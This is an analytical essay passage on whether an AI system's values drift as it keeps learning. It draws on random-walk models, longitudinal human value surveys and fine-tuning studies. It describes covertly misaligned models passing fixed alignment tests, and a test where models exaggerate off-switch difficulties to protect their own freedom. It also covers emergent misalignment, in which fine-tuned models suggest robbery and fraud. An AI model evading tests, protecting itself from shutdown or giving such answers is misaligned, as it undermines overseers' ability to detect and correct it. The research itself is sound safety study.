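Random steps are a favourable assumption, because they partly cancel. The ward that changed the doctor pushed in the same direction every day. If each update moves the values by *b* in a constant direction, the distance after *n* updates is *bn*, and *k* = *D*/*b*:

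| Step as a share of *D* | *k* with random steps | *k* with a steady push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A weak push eventually moves values further than much larger random steps do, if it goes on long enough. If each random step is a hundredth of *D* and the push is a thousandth of *D* per update, the push catches up with the random movement after (*a*/*b*)² = 100 updates. It takes the values past *D* after about 1,000 updates, while random steps alone would need 10,000. Estimating *k* therefore requires looking for small, consistent pressures, which noise easily hides in a short experiment.

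### Adding a pull towards the original values

In the third variant, something draws the values back. This could be continued training on the original goal, the agent's own habit of rereading what it once stood for, or a reset to an earlier saved state. Before each random step, let the values return a fraction *r* of the way to where they began. Their average squared distance then stops growing once the pull removes as much as each step adds, which happens at

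*s*² = *a*² / (1 − (1 − *r*)²)

where *s* is the typical distance from the start. With *a* at a tenth of *D* and *r* at 0.2, *s* is a sixth of *D*. If the steps follow a bell curve, the system then spends about one update in 500 million beyond *D*. Without the pull, *k* would be 100. Halving the pull to 0.1 has a surprisingly large effect, because the system then spends about one update in 76,000 beyond *D*. Large departures remain possible, but their frequency depends extremely steeply on the strength of the correction.

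A pull also limits how far a steady push can move the values. With a push of *b* per update, the values settle at a distance *b*/*r* from their origin, where the push and pull balance. If *b* is a hundredth of *D* and *r* is 0.2, that distance is a twentieth of *D*, and the values stay near there. If *b* exceeds *r* times *D*, the correction fails because the values settle past the threshold.

Researchers use the same mathematics for other kinds of drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) models how a chatbot's behaviour changes over a long conversation as a bounded random process with a restoring force. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) presents a simple model of how the brain represents smells, in which random changes accumulate between encounters with an odour and learning pulls the representation back. Without learning, the variance grows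 in proportion to time, and learning makes this random spread smaller. Learning therefore reduces drift in this model, whereas under the hypothesis it causes drift. Learning can have either effect on a given mind, depending on whether what it learns includes the thing that needs preserving.

Wilam tracked the weights in one layer of the code model and found signs that they were confined. Early in training, the weights moved 0.65 times as far over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as independent random steps would have taken them. Late in training, they moved only 0.30 times as far. Wilam could not say what confined the weights or why the confinement tightened, and he studied only one training run of one model.

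The pull limits drift only in the directions where it acts. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked this out for a small network that keeps training after it has mastered its task. The randomness of training moves the weights in every direction. Training counteracts movement that would harm performance, which keeps it bounded, but movement that leaves performance unchanged accumulates like a random walk. In such a network, a value would be protected from drift if it affected measured performance, but otherwise it could drift without anyone noticing.

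The target of the pull also matters. *CRAFT* takes a part of the model that similar tasks share and penalizes departures from its current state. This makes each step smaller but does not pull the model back to where it was ten tasks ago. In terms of the model above, it lowers *a* and leaves *r* at zero, so small changes can still add up to a large one.

### Would every learner have the same ratio?

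In the random-step model, *k* is fixed only if every competitive learner has the same *a*/*D* and none corrects its drift. (With a steady push, they would all need the same *b*/*D*.) Research on forgetting gives good reason to doubt this, at least if values behave like other things a network has learned.

The training method can affect how much else changes when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Both led to similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved considerably more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the ones it originally gave, and reinforcement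 learning tends to find a solution close to the original.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to the output weights for word fragments that rarely occur in the new training text. Raising one constant in the training algorithm for the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven configurations, without harming the new learning. If a similar change shrank the random steps in a system's values by the same share, *k* would rise by a factor of about 2.7 to 9.7. The change had to be made during training, because editing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost.

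A learner can also divide a lesson into smaller updates, for example by replacing one large update with a hundred, each a hundredth of the size, within the same reaction time. The intended effects all point the same way, so they add up to the full lesson. If the side effects on values are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving a tenth of the original disturbance and raising *k* a hundredfold. If the lesson itself pushes values in one direction, dividing it does not help.

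*Synaptic weight dynamics underlying memory consolidation* describes a related advantage that brains get from consolidation, the transfer of learning from one site in the brain to another. A circuit that adapts quickly does well within a practice session but tends to begin the next one badly, because it has adapted to the last session's quirks. A slow circuit starts each session closer to the right answer but improves less during it. Consolidation eases this trade-off by averaging over sessions. An agent that kept its values in its slow-learning part could react within a day, while its values took decades to drift.

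The ratio may not even be constant within a single brain. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, representational drift is fastest in the hippocampus, which is specialised for rapid learning, and usually slower in regions that handle sensation and movement. It is also unclear whether more learning means faster drift. They cite simulations in which learning additional tasks could speed up the drift of earlier ones, and an experiment in which exposing mice to new environments slowed drift down. These findings don't measure values, but they count against assuming that everything a learner stores must change at one characteristic rate.

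Entrenchment can also stabilize values, by shrinking the side effects of successive updates. Suppose the second update's side effect is half the size of the first's, the third's is a third, and so on. The average squared distance then approaches 1.64*a*², so if *a* is a tenth of *D*, the values typically stay less than 13% of the way to a noticeable change, however many updates follow. But if a network reduces side effects by learning less from each lesson, it gradually stops adapting, and according to the claim about competition, faster rivals will overtake it. The hypothesis requires every route to stability to have a drawback like this, but the results on forgetting suggest that some do not.

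### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In November 2025, *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is close to the hypothesis about learning but more specific about the direction of drift. The paper calls an AI system aligned if its behaviour and aims match what its developers specified. The hypothesis is that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment, as long as their tests are fixed and imperfect.

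Clymer and colleagues illustrate the argument for drift with a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in the pot is a special arrangement, and random molecular motion spreads it out. An aligned system is also a special arrangement of weights and memories, so random changes should tend to make it less aligned. Selection for alignment could counter this, as a burner keeps the pot warm, but it might eventually run out, as the burner's gas does. When developers train a language model against a fixed automatic scorer, the model eventually learns to give answers that score well for bad reasons, such as ones full of words like "wedding" and "family", so the developers stop the training early. Clymer and colleagues suspect that, for any fixed test of alignment, random drift would eventually produce misalignment that the test misses.

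They also raise a serious objection to this argument. A system whose developers test it can't drift just anywhere, because they will notice and correct most kinds of misalignment. It has to end up covertly misaligned, with bad aims and good test results, and that is a special arrangement too. One could run the analogy backwards and predict that covertly misaligned systems will drift into alignment. Something has to break the symmetry, and their candidate is a counting argument with three parts:

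- Far more settings of the weights produce covert misalignment than produce alignment.
- Training can move a system from the aligned settings to the covertly misaligned ones without passing through settings that perform worse.
- After enough updates, a system is more likely to be in a larger region than in a smaller one, wherever it started.

As far as they knew, nobody had tested any of these claims. The second could easily be false. Fooling a lie detector might require distorting internal representations that the system also uses to reason well, in which case ordinary training would counteract the change. This would act like the pull in the random-step model, without developers having to add it. The first claim also has little support so far. Clymer and colleagues observe that most known misbehaviour in language models resembles characters from the training text or habits that training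 rewarded, rather than goals that a model reached by chance. Their own small fine-tuning test was inconclusive, and they guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice.

The counting argument also leaves the timescale open, because it describes where a system would end up after unlimited time but not how fast it would get there. Coffee cools to room temperature in both a vacuum flask and an open cup, but it takes hours longer in the flask. Even if all three parts of the argument are true, *k* could be 30 for one design and 30 million for another.

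### Selection against fast drifters

To get a sense of the speed, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents. All of them start out aligned. Each has a drift probability, which is its chance of becoming misaligned at any step, and is either detectable or undetectable if that happens. At every step:

1. Each aligned agent becomes misaligned with its own drift probability.
2. The developers remove every misaligned agent that is detectable.
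3. An aligned newcomer replaces each removed agent, with a drift probability and a detectability drawn from those present in the population.

Alignment declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, even though undetectable misaligned agents stay forever. Agents that drift frequently tend to reveal themselves early, and the developers remove the ones they can detect. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20. The expected drift time therefore rises linearly with the number of steps.

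The slow decline follows from that line. Suppose the expected drift time after *n* steps is *c* × *n*, for some constant *c*. An aligned agent's chance of drifting at the next step is then about 1/(*cn*), so the aligned share *A* changes at the rate

d*A*/d*n* = −*A*/(*cn*)

Dividing by *A* and adding up from the first step gives ln *A* = −(1/*c*) ln *n*, or

*A* = *n*^(−1/*c*)

When *c* is large and the decline is still small, this is close to 1 − (ln *n*)/*c*, the logarithmic fall in the simulation. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps multiplies the aligned share by the same factor:

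| *c* | Aligned after 10 steps | After 1,000 | After 1 million | Steps until half have drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 3% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 10 | 79% | 50% | 25% | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 89% | 71% | 50% | about 1 million |

The derivation assumes that all agents at a given step are alike and that agents that drift are never replaced, whereas in the simulation aligned newcomers replace some of them. Still, it shows why a modest difference in *c* has a large effect. Half of the agents have drifted after 2^*c* steps, so doubling *c* from 10 to 20 multiplies that time by about a thousand.

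The value of *c* depends on the agents the developers start with. In the first simulation, many drift probabilities were close to zero, so selection had many very stable agents to favour. When Clymer and colleagues changed the starting distribution, the expected drift time still rose linearly, but more slowly, and more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift levelled off. They concluded that drift could be either too slow to matter or very fast. In a second toy model, which used gradient descent instead of selection, the outcome depended on factors such as how noisy the detector was and how much capability a system lost by evading it.

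A simpler case, without replacements, shows the role of the starting population. If drift probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the agents that have not drifted after *n* steps have an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) of drifting at the next step. That is 1 in 12 after 10 steps and 1 in 102 after 100, so the survivors keep getting more stable. If instead no agent has a drift probability below 1 in 1,000, selection can raise the expected drift time to about 1,000 steps at most. Once it reaches that limit, the aligned share halves about every 700 steps.

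If each step is one reaction time, the first simulation contradicts a fixed drift ratio, because the ratio of the surviving agents rises as selection goes on. But this happens only because the simulation began with some agents that hardly drift, and according to the hypothesis, no competitive agents are like that. If every competitive learner had a *k* of 30, they would all drift at the same rate, and selection among them would have no effect on drift. The simulation therefore cannot refute the hypothesis, but it does show that its result depends heavily on whether minds differ in their rate of drift. Clymer and colleagues report that some of their friends have kept roughly the same values for more than a decade, which they offer as informal evidence that human minds do differ.

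## Observation: how fast human values change while people keep learning

Researchers have asked thousands of people the same questions about their values year after year. Humans are the only general intelligence with a long record of this kind. If the hypothesis holds for them, their values should change at a measurable rate, and should change faster when they learn faster.

### What a survey of values measures

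Much of this research uses a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten types of value in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change (a taste for novelty and independence) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world). Participants rate how important each value is to them, and researchers compare the ratings across years in two main ways.

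Suppose three people rate security at 3, 5 and 7, and ten years later at 4, 6 and 8. The average has risen by a point, but rank-order stability, which is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, is 1 because it doesn't register a change that everyone shares. If the later ratings are 7, 5 and 3 instead, the correlation is −1, but the average hasn't changed because the individual changes cancel out.

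Both numbers measure stated priorities, which are a loose guide to what people ultimately want. The doctor who came to care mostly about clearing beds might give "helpful" the top rating at both 25 and 45, and a survey would record no change. A survey can also record a change when a person's final aims have stayed the same. A new parent who starts to rate security more highly may still want the wellbeing of the people they love, and have learned that it now depends on a quiet street. Researchers also often subtract each person's average rating from their scores, so the score for one value can fall because others have risen.

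### How fast adults change

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. The participants answered the same 36 questions seven times. The correlation between the first two surveys, a year apart, averaged 0.53 across nine values. The correlation between the first and last surveys, twelve years apart, averaged 0.44.

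The small difference between those numbers implies that most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is noise, such as passing moods and careless answers, which affects a one-year comparison as much as a twelve-year one. If real changes in people's values had lowered the correlation to 0.53 in one year and had continued at that rate, it would have been close to zero after twelve.

A rough calculation separates the noise from the lasting change. Suppose noise multiplies every correlation by the same factor *R*, and real change multiplies it by *q* each year. Then

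*R* × *q* = 0.532 and *R* × *q*¹² = 0.441

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *q*¹¹ = 0.829, so *q* is about 0.983 and *R* about 0.54. Without the noise, the correlation over twelve years would be about 0.81.

We can convert a correlation into a distance measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. If that spread stays constant, the typical change in a person's score is √(2 × (1 − correlation)) standard deviations. On these assumptions, the Dutch participants typically moved about 0.6 standard deviations in twelve years. They would take about 8 years to move half a standard deviation and about 41 to move a whole one.

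These estimates can replace the made-up human figure of 30 years. If the reaction timescale is the year it takes to learn a new job, *k* is about 8 with the smaller margin and about 41 with the larger one. Both values are probably lower than the human drift ratio, because people would endorse some of the change. But only 24% of the people who answered the values questions in 2008 completed all seven surveys, and they may have had steadier lives than those who dropped out.

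The same calculation gives quite different results for different generations:

| Generation | Average age in 2008 | Correlation over 12 years | Estimated years to move one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 21 | 0.34 | 18 |
| Generation X | 37 | 0.43 | 37 |
| Baby-boomers | 54 | 0.47 | 55 |
| Silent generation | 68 | 0.40 | 27 |

The last column assumes that all generations answer equally consistently, which may be wrong. Leijen and colleagues suggest that cognitive decline may have led some of the oldest participants to understand the questions less reliably, in which case 27 years is too short. The sample also included only 106 Millennials. Still, the values of people in their twenties seem to have changed considerably faster than those of people in their fifties.

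Average change was slow as well. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. The largest shift was in conservation, which rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years. Openness to change fell during their thirties but returned to its earlier level by their mid-forties, so surveys at only the start and end would have missed the change. Smallenbroek and colleagues also analysed a representative German sample covering 26 years, and concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth.

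Long studies like these are rare. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most longitudinal research on adults' values covers between three months and three years. The shorter studies mostly found stability. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders over three years and found their priorities highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were 20 to 28 at the start. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. These correlations are higher than the Dutch participants' over a single year, which suggests that questionnaires differ considerably in measurement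 noise.

### Do values change faster when people learn faster?

If *k* were the same throughout life, people's values would change fastest when they learned fastest, and settle only as their learning slowed. Childhood fits this well. There is more evidence on personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, than on values. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies of these traits. It estimated the correlation between trait scores measured 6.7 years apart as 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70.

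The evidence for adults is less consistent. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a larger meta-analysis with data on rank-order stability from 178,503 people, found that stability increased little after age 25. If that is right, personalities are about as changeable at 55 as at 30. In the Dutch estimates, by contrast, values change three times as fast among Millennials as among baby-boomers. For *k* to be the same in both groups, baby-boomers would also have to take three times as long to learn the same job. That may be true of some jobs, but these studies do not report how fast their participants learned.

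Students in demanding courses offer a more direct comparison. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of 0.56 between the first and sixth years of medical school. This is close to what Roberts and DelVecchio estimated for the college years in general, so an exceptional amount of learning did not visibly reshuffle the students. Their average agreeableness, however, rose by 0.72 standard deviations, which is a lot. In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, a study of ordinary college students over four years, average agreeableness did not change. Medical training may therefore push students in a particular direction. If so, what people learn, and among whom, matters more than how much they learn. (The doctor on the ward is also a reminder that agreeableness is a way of behaving towards others, and someone can become more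 agreeable while caring about different things.)

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked whether adults' opinions and habits change for good or merely fluctuate. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey, which questioned the same Americans three times over four years, and compared two models. Under "active updating", a change becomes the new starting point, so the second answer is the best guide to the third. Under "settled dispositions", people wobble around a fixed baseline, so the first and second answers are equally good guides. Their equation allows for a mixture:

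expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how consistently people answer. The weight *φ* is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and approaches 1 if changes last. For most items *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40% of them showed no sign of lasting change.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all the changes had been noise, about half of the 257 would have kept their new answer in the third survey. Instead, 147 did, which is 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey concluded that less than 1% of the sample showed evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low. If *x* people changed for good and the remaining 257 − *x* split evenly, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, so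 *x* is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. If 1.6% of people change for good every two years, about 28% will do so at least once in forty years.

Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest *φ* of any item. It was 0.95 in the panel where Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second surveys, but only 0.57 in a later panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. People noticed that the question now concerned a different administration and revised their answers within two years. Most of their views on gender, family and race stayed the same over a similar interval. Adults can evidently learn quickly about the world while their more basic commitments hardly change. One would expect this if the two were at least partly separate, though the survey cannot show whether the brain stores them apart.

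A second analysis in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) tested each item separately in each panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. A gun stays in the house until somebody removes it, so its presence on the list suggests the method works.

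But four years is a short time to look for a process that may take decades. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used longer panels from five countries and found strong evidence that individuals change lastingly, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides hardly disagree, since almost everyone changes a little on most things, and that it is more useful to ask how much. Across 609 items from seven panels, they split the systematic variation in people's answers into stable differences between people and lasting change within them. Lasting change made up 9.4% of this variation for the median item. Its share was highest for questions about things that had themselves changed,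 such as political leaders or the respondent's finances, and very low for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties.

A 9.4% share can correspond to a sizeable movement. If a person moves steadily by a distance *d* during a panel, their variance around their own midpoint is *d*²/12. For that to be 9.4% of the total variance, with differences between people making up the rest, *d* has to be about 1.1 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, because a trend fitted to a handful of answers also picks up some noise. It still agrees better with the Dutch estimate than with the idea that adults barely change.

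Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree. On more than 80% of the items, lasting change played a smaller part among graduates. Graduates have presumably done more formal learning and may well follow the news more closely, yet they seem to drift less. College may settle people's views early, but whatever the reason, the result fits poorly with a hypothesis that ties the speed of drift to the speed of learning.

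### How a society can change while its members do not

Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later that opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Generational turnover alone can cause such changes.

In the Netherlands, for example, Leijen and colleagues found that Millennials valued pleasure and comfort far more than the Silent generation did, but no generation changed on this value over twelve years. If that continues, Dutch society will become more hedonistic as older generations die, even if no one's values drift. Generational replacement and individual change can also happen at the same time. American opinion on both gay marriage and marijuana shifted considerably. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, while most of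 the change on marijuana came from generational replacement.

When values change only because new adults replace old ones, the speed of the change depends on how long people live and how much newcomers differ from their elders. A simple model, again invented for illustration, shows this. Imagine a society where no adult ever changes their mind, adult life lasts *L* years, and equal numbers die and come of age each year. After *t* years, a share *t*/*L* of the adults are new. Suppose 20% of today's adults hold some value, along with 60% of everyone who comes of age from now on. If adult life lasts 60 years, half of the adults are new after 30 years, and 40% of all adults hold the value. If adult life lasts 600 years, only 5% are new by then, and 22% hold the value. If the adults learned new jobs ten times faster, neither result would change.

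The same goes for rulers. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Longer lives would slow the turnover of leaders only if leaders usually lose power by dying rather than through a coup or a lost war.

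Historical change may be a useful guide to institutions that keep replacing their members. If developers replace an AI system with a newly trained one every year, its generations are very short, and the values of an organisation that relies on it could drift quickly even if each version kept its own values perfectly.

### Which causes of drift a machine would share

Finnveden and colleagues give an evolutionary explanation for four causes of human value drift: bodily condition, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. People pursue goals that tended to produce more descendants in the past, such as food, status and the safety of their children, rather than deliberately trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The most useful mix of these goals is different for the starving and the well fed, or for the young and the old, so it is unsurprising that people's goals shift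 with their circumstances. A system that aims directly at what its designers trained it to do has no obvious need for such shifts.

Hunger and ageing are the easiest causes of drift to leave out of an artificial system. A robot with a low battery may postpone a task to recharge, but it need not care less about the task afterwards. Software can run for years without anything like puberty or old age. This could remove part of the drift seen in humans, since *Personality Trait Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, 2021) reports that both genetic and environmental influences contribute to changes in personality.

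Social pressure is harder to rule out. Kiley and Vaisey found signs of lasting change on all six of their questions about gay rights, during years when leading politicians publicly changed their position. Some of the people who followed may have been persuaded by a good argument, and others may have adopted the view because it was becoming popular. A machine that learns from human writing could learn to defer to the majority even though it doesn't need friends, and its makers may reward it for agreeing with users.

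Taking in new information is the one cause of value change that a designer cannot remove, because every learner does it. But there is little evidence that it changes adults' values much. Bleidorn and colleagues report that the effects of particular experiences on personality are generally small and hard to replicate. Even the birth of a first child, which many parents describe as transforming, had little effect on the main personality traits in studies that compared new parents with similar people.

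The evolutionary explanation best accounts for changes that most people share at a given stage of life, such as the German activists' growing attachment to order and tradition. It accounts less well for individual changes, which seem to be larger. The shared shifts were at most about 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years, while the Dutch estimate implies that individuals typically moved 0.6 standard deviations in 12 years, in various directions. Some of this individual variation may be a useful response to different lives, and some may be only a side effect of keeping values in a brain that never stops learning, like the random steps in the model of entangled values. A machine with entangled values would have the same side effect, even if its designers left out all the mechanisms for changing values that evolution favored in humans.

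Nobody has worked out how much of human drift comes from each of the four causes. In the random-step model, *k* is inversely proportional to the average squared size of the steps. If new information accounted for a quarter of that average in humans, a machine that drifted only because of new information would have four times the human *k*. If it accounted for a hundredth, the machine's *k* would be a hundred times the human one, which would still be far too low for lock-in lasting a million years.

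### What one species can show

People's values are unlikely to be permanently fixed. Bleidorn and colleagues put the rank-order stability of personality at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years and at about 0.2 over thirty or more. At 0.2, teenagers' answers predict only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation among the same people in late middle age. Some of the remainder is noise, but noise alone would not explain why the correlation falls as the interval grows.

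A general law about learners needs more than this, because humans all have much the same kind of brain and take roughly similar times to learn. Suppose it takes people a year to learn a job and 41 years to move one standard deviation. At least three rules fit those two numbers:

- Values move one standard deviation for every 41 jobs' worth of learning time.
- Values move one standard deviation every 41 years, however fast the learner is.
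- Values move by a certain amount over each natural lifespan.

For a machine that learns a job in a month, the first rule predicts a drift timescale of about three and a half years, and the second predicts 41 years. The third makes no prediction because the machine has no natural lifespan. Only the first rule is the hypothesis, and even a perfect record of human values would not by itself favour it over the other two.

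*Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* compares ratings of the same chimpanzees ten years apart. Dominance was strongly stable, extraversion was relatively stable, and the other four traits were less stable. This suggests that long-term change in temperament is not unique to humans. But temperament ratings are weak evidence of an animal's aims, and chimpanzees are too closely related to us to represent learners in general.

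Differences among humans are a more promising source of evidence. People born later have had to keep up with more new technology, so if the hypothesis is right, they might also change faster. *Birth-Cohort Differences in Adults' Personality Trajectories* (2022), which used the Seattle Longitudinal Study, found this only for agreeableness. Lersch found that change in attitudes and values varied more from person to person in younger cohorts. Neither result is a proper test, because birth date is a crude proxy for how fast someone learns. A better study would measure how long each participant takes to master a new skill and then track their values for twenty years. If the quick learners' values did not change faster than the slow learners', that would be strong evidence against the first rule, at least for humans.

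## Experiments: what further training does to a language model's values

Researchers routinely copy a language model, train the copy on a new task and compare it with the original. This is impossible with a person, but a model is a file of weights. Researchers can also train one copy on more data than another, repeat the same training from the same starting point, and test the model at any point during training.

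### How to measure the change

A basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a fixed set of questions that reveal its priorities, several times each, and record how often it gives each kind of answer.
2. Train it on something that has nothing to do with values, such as chemistry or programming.
3. Ask the same questions again at intervals during the training.
4. Repeat the experiment with a fresh copy and a different lesson, for example correct code instead of faulty code. This separates the effect of what the model learns from the effect of learning anything at all.

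Some apparent changes in a model's values are weak evidence of drift. If a model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, the rate measured from 100 answers will typically be off by about three percentage points, so a small rise between two tests may be chance. Training can also damage a model so that it answers incoherently, which is different from giving it a new aim.

Repeated runs from the same start also help to separate random steps from a steady push, because only a steady push should take them all to much the same place. A single run with only one lesson can't separate the two, so it leaves *k* very uncertain even if it measures the size of the first step exactly.

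Clymer and colleagues, who proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, ran a small experiment to see whether models become misaligned when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned models and then gave them emails in which obeying the law conflicted with protecting themselves. In one email, a policy team is lobbying against a law that would require off switches on advanced AI systems. The model can assess the technical difficulties honestly, or exaggerate them to frighten legislators and so protect its own freedom to operate.

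A LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters barely changed. In gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, misalignment rose and then fell. A steady push would not have reversed like this, though a single random walk can move back towards its start. Clymer and colleagues did not know why the two models differed. Neither result gives a drift ratio, because the LLaMA model changed too little to time and the change in gpt-4o-mini did not last.

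They also mention DeepSeek-r1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers did not train it to be honest or harmless. Its written reasoning was still mostly benign. If models became misaligned whenever nobody prevented it, this model should have been clearly misaligned.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Other training changes a model's behavior quickly and drastically. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, on code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

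In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Then they trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

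The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original GPT-4o would presumably have condemned these suggestions, so the change fits the definition of value drift, at least to the extent that a model's behavior reveals its aims. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly worse effect than obviously wrong ones.

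The copies that learned correct answers did not become misaligned. This comparison is more informative about the drift hypothesis than the bank robbery is. Both groups studied the same subjects with equally large sets of examples, but only one group's conduct deteriorated, so the difference came from the content of the training. Anyone who claims that learning itself causes drift would have to explain why the group taught correct answers stayed as it was.

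The models also changed in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues examined them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, one of which corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned copy reduced the misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

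Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained models converged on nearly the same internal direction, whereas random steps would have moved them in different directions.

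Training on bad examples seems to bring out a character that the model had already learned from human writing. This is more like an actor switching roles than like the drift in the random-step model, where values move a little with each update. The speed of the switch depends on how easily the examples bring out the other character.

### How the change grows, and how easily it reverses

If learning drives the change in values, a model that learns its training material more thoroughly should change more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this mainly on Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, along with some versions of Phi-4. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the error on the training material fell. They also varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the updates at each stage, to look for a run that learned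 bad financial advice just as well but behaved better in general. They found no meaningful exception, and the apparent differences between schedules shrank as they added test questions.

This is some of the best evidence that a change in values can follow learning closely, but the models were trained on harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser degree.

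That seems to conflict with the healthy copies of GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues had used GPT-4o itself to write their correct answers, so training on them hardly changed the model's usual manner. When they used human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Perhaps training on the chemistry answers partly undid the model's training as a polite assistant, and it went back to being less careful. A commenter on the essay by Clymer and colleagues argues that this is what happens by default when a model's fine-tuning is broken: the model moves back towards how it behaved before.

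Some data support the idea that misaligned models are returning to earlier behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the version of the model from before any assistant training, and found that their harmlessness scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.3 on the two larger test sets. But a return to earlier behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues used the wrong answers to train a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

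Reversion would complicate the idea of a pull towards original values, because a system may tend to return to more than one state. It could return to the values its developers chose, or to whatever it absorbed from the internet before that.

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, then trained it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, a thirtieth of the number in the original data set, it no longer gave misaligned answers on their tests. Even examples unrelated to alignment could restore a model. If brief retraining can undo the effects of each round of harmful training, those effects need not accumulate.

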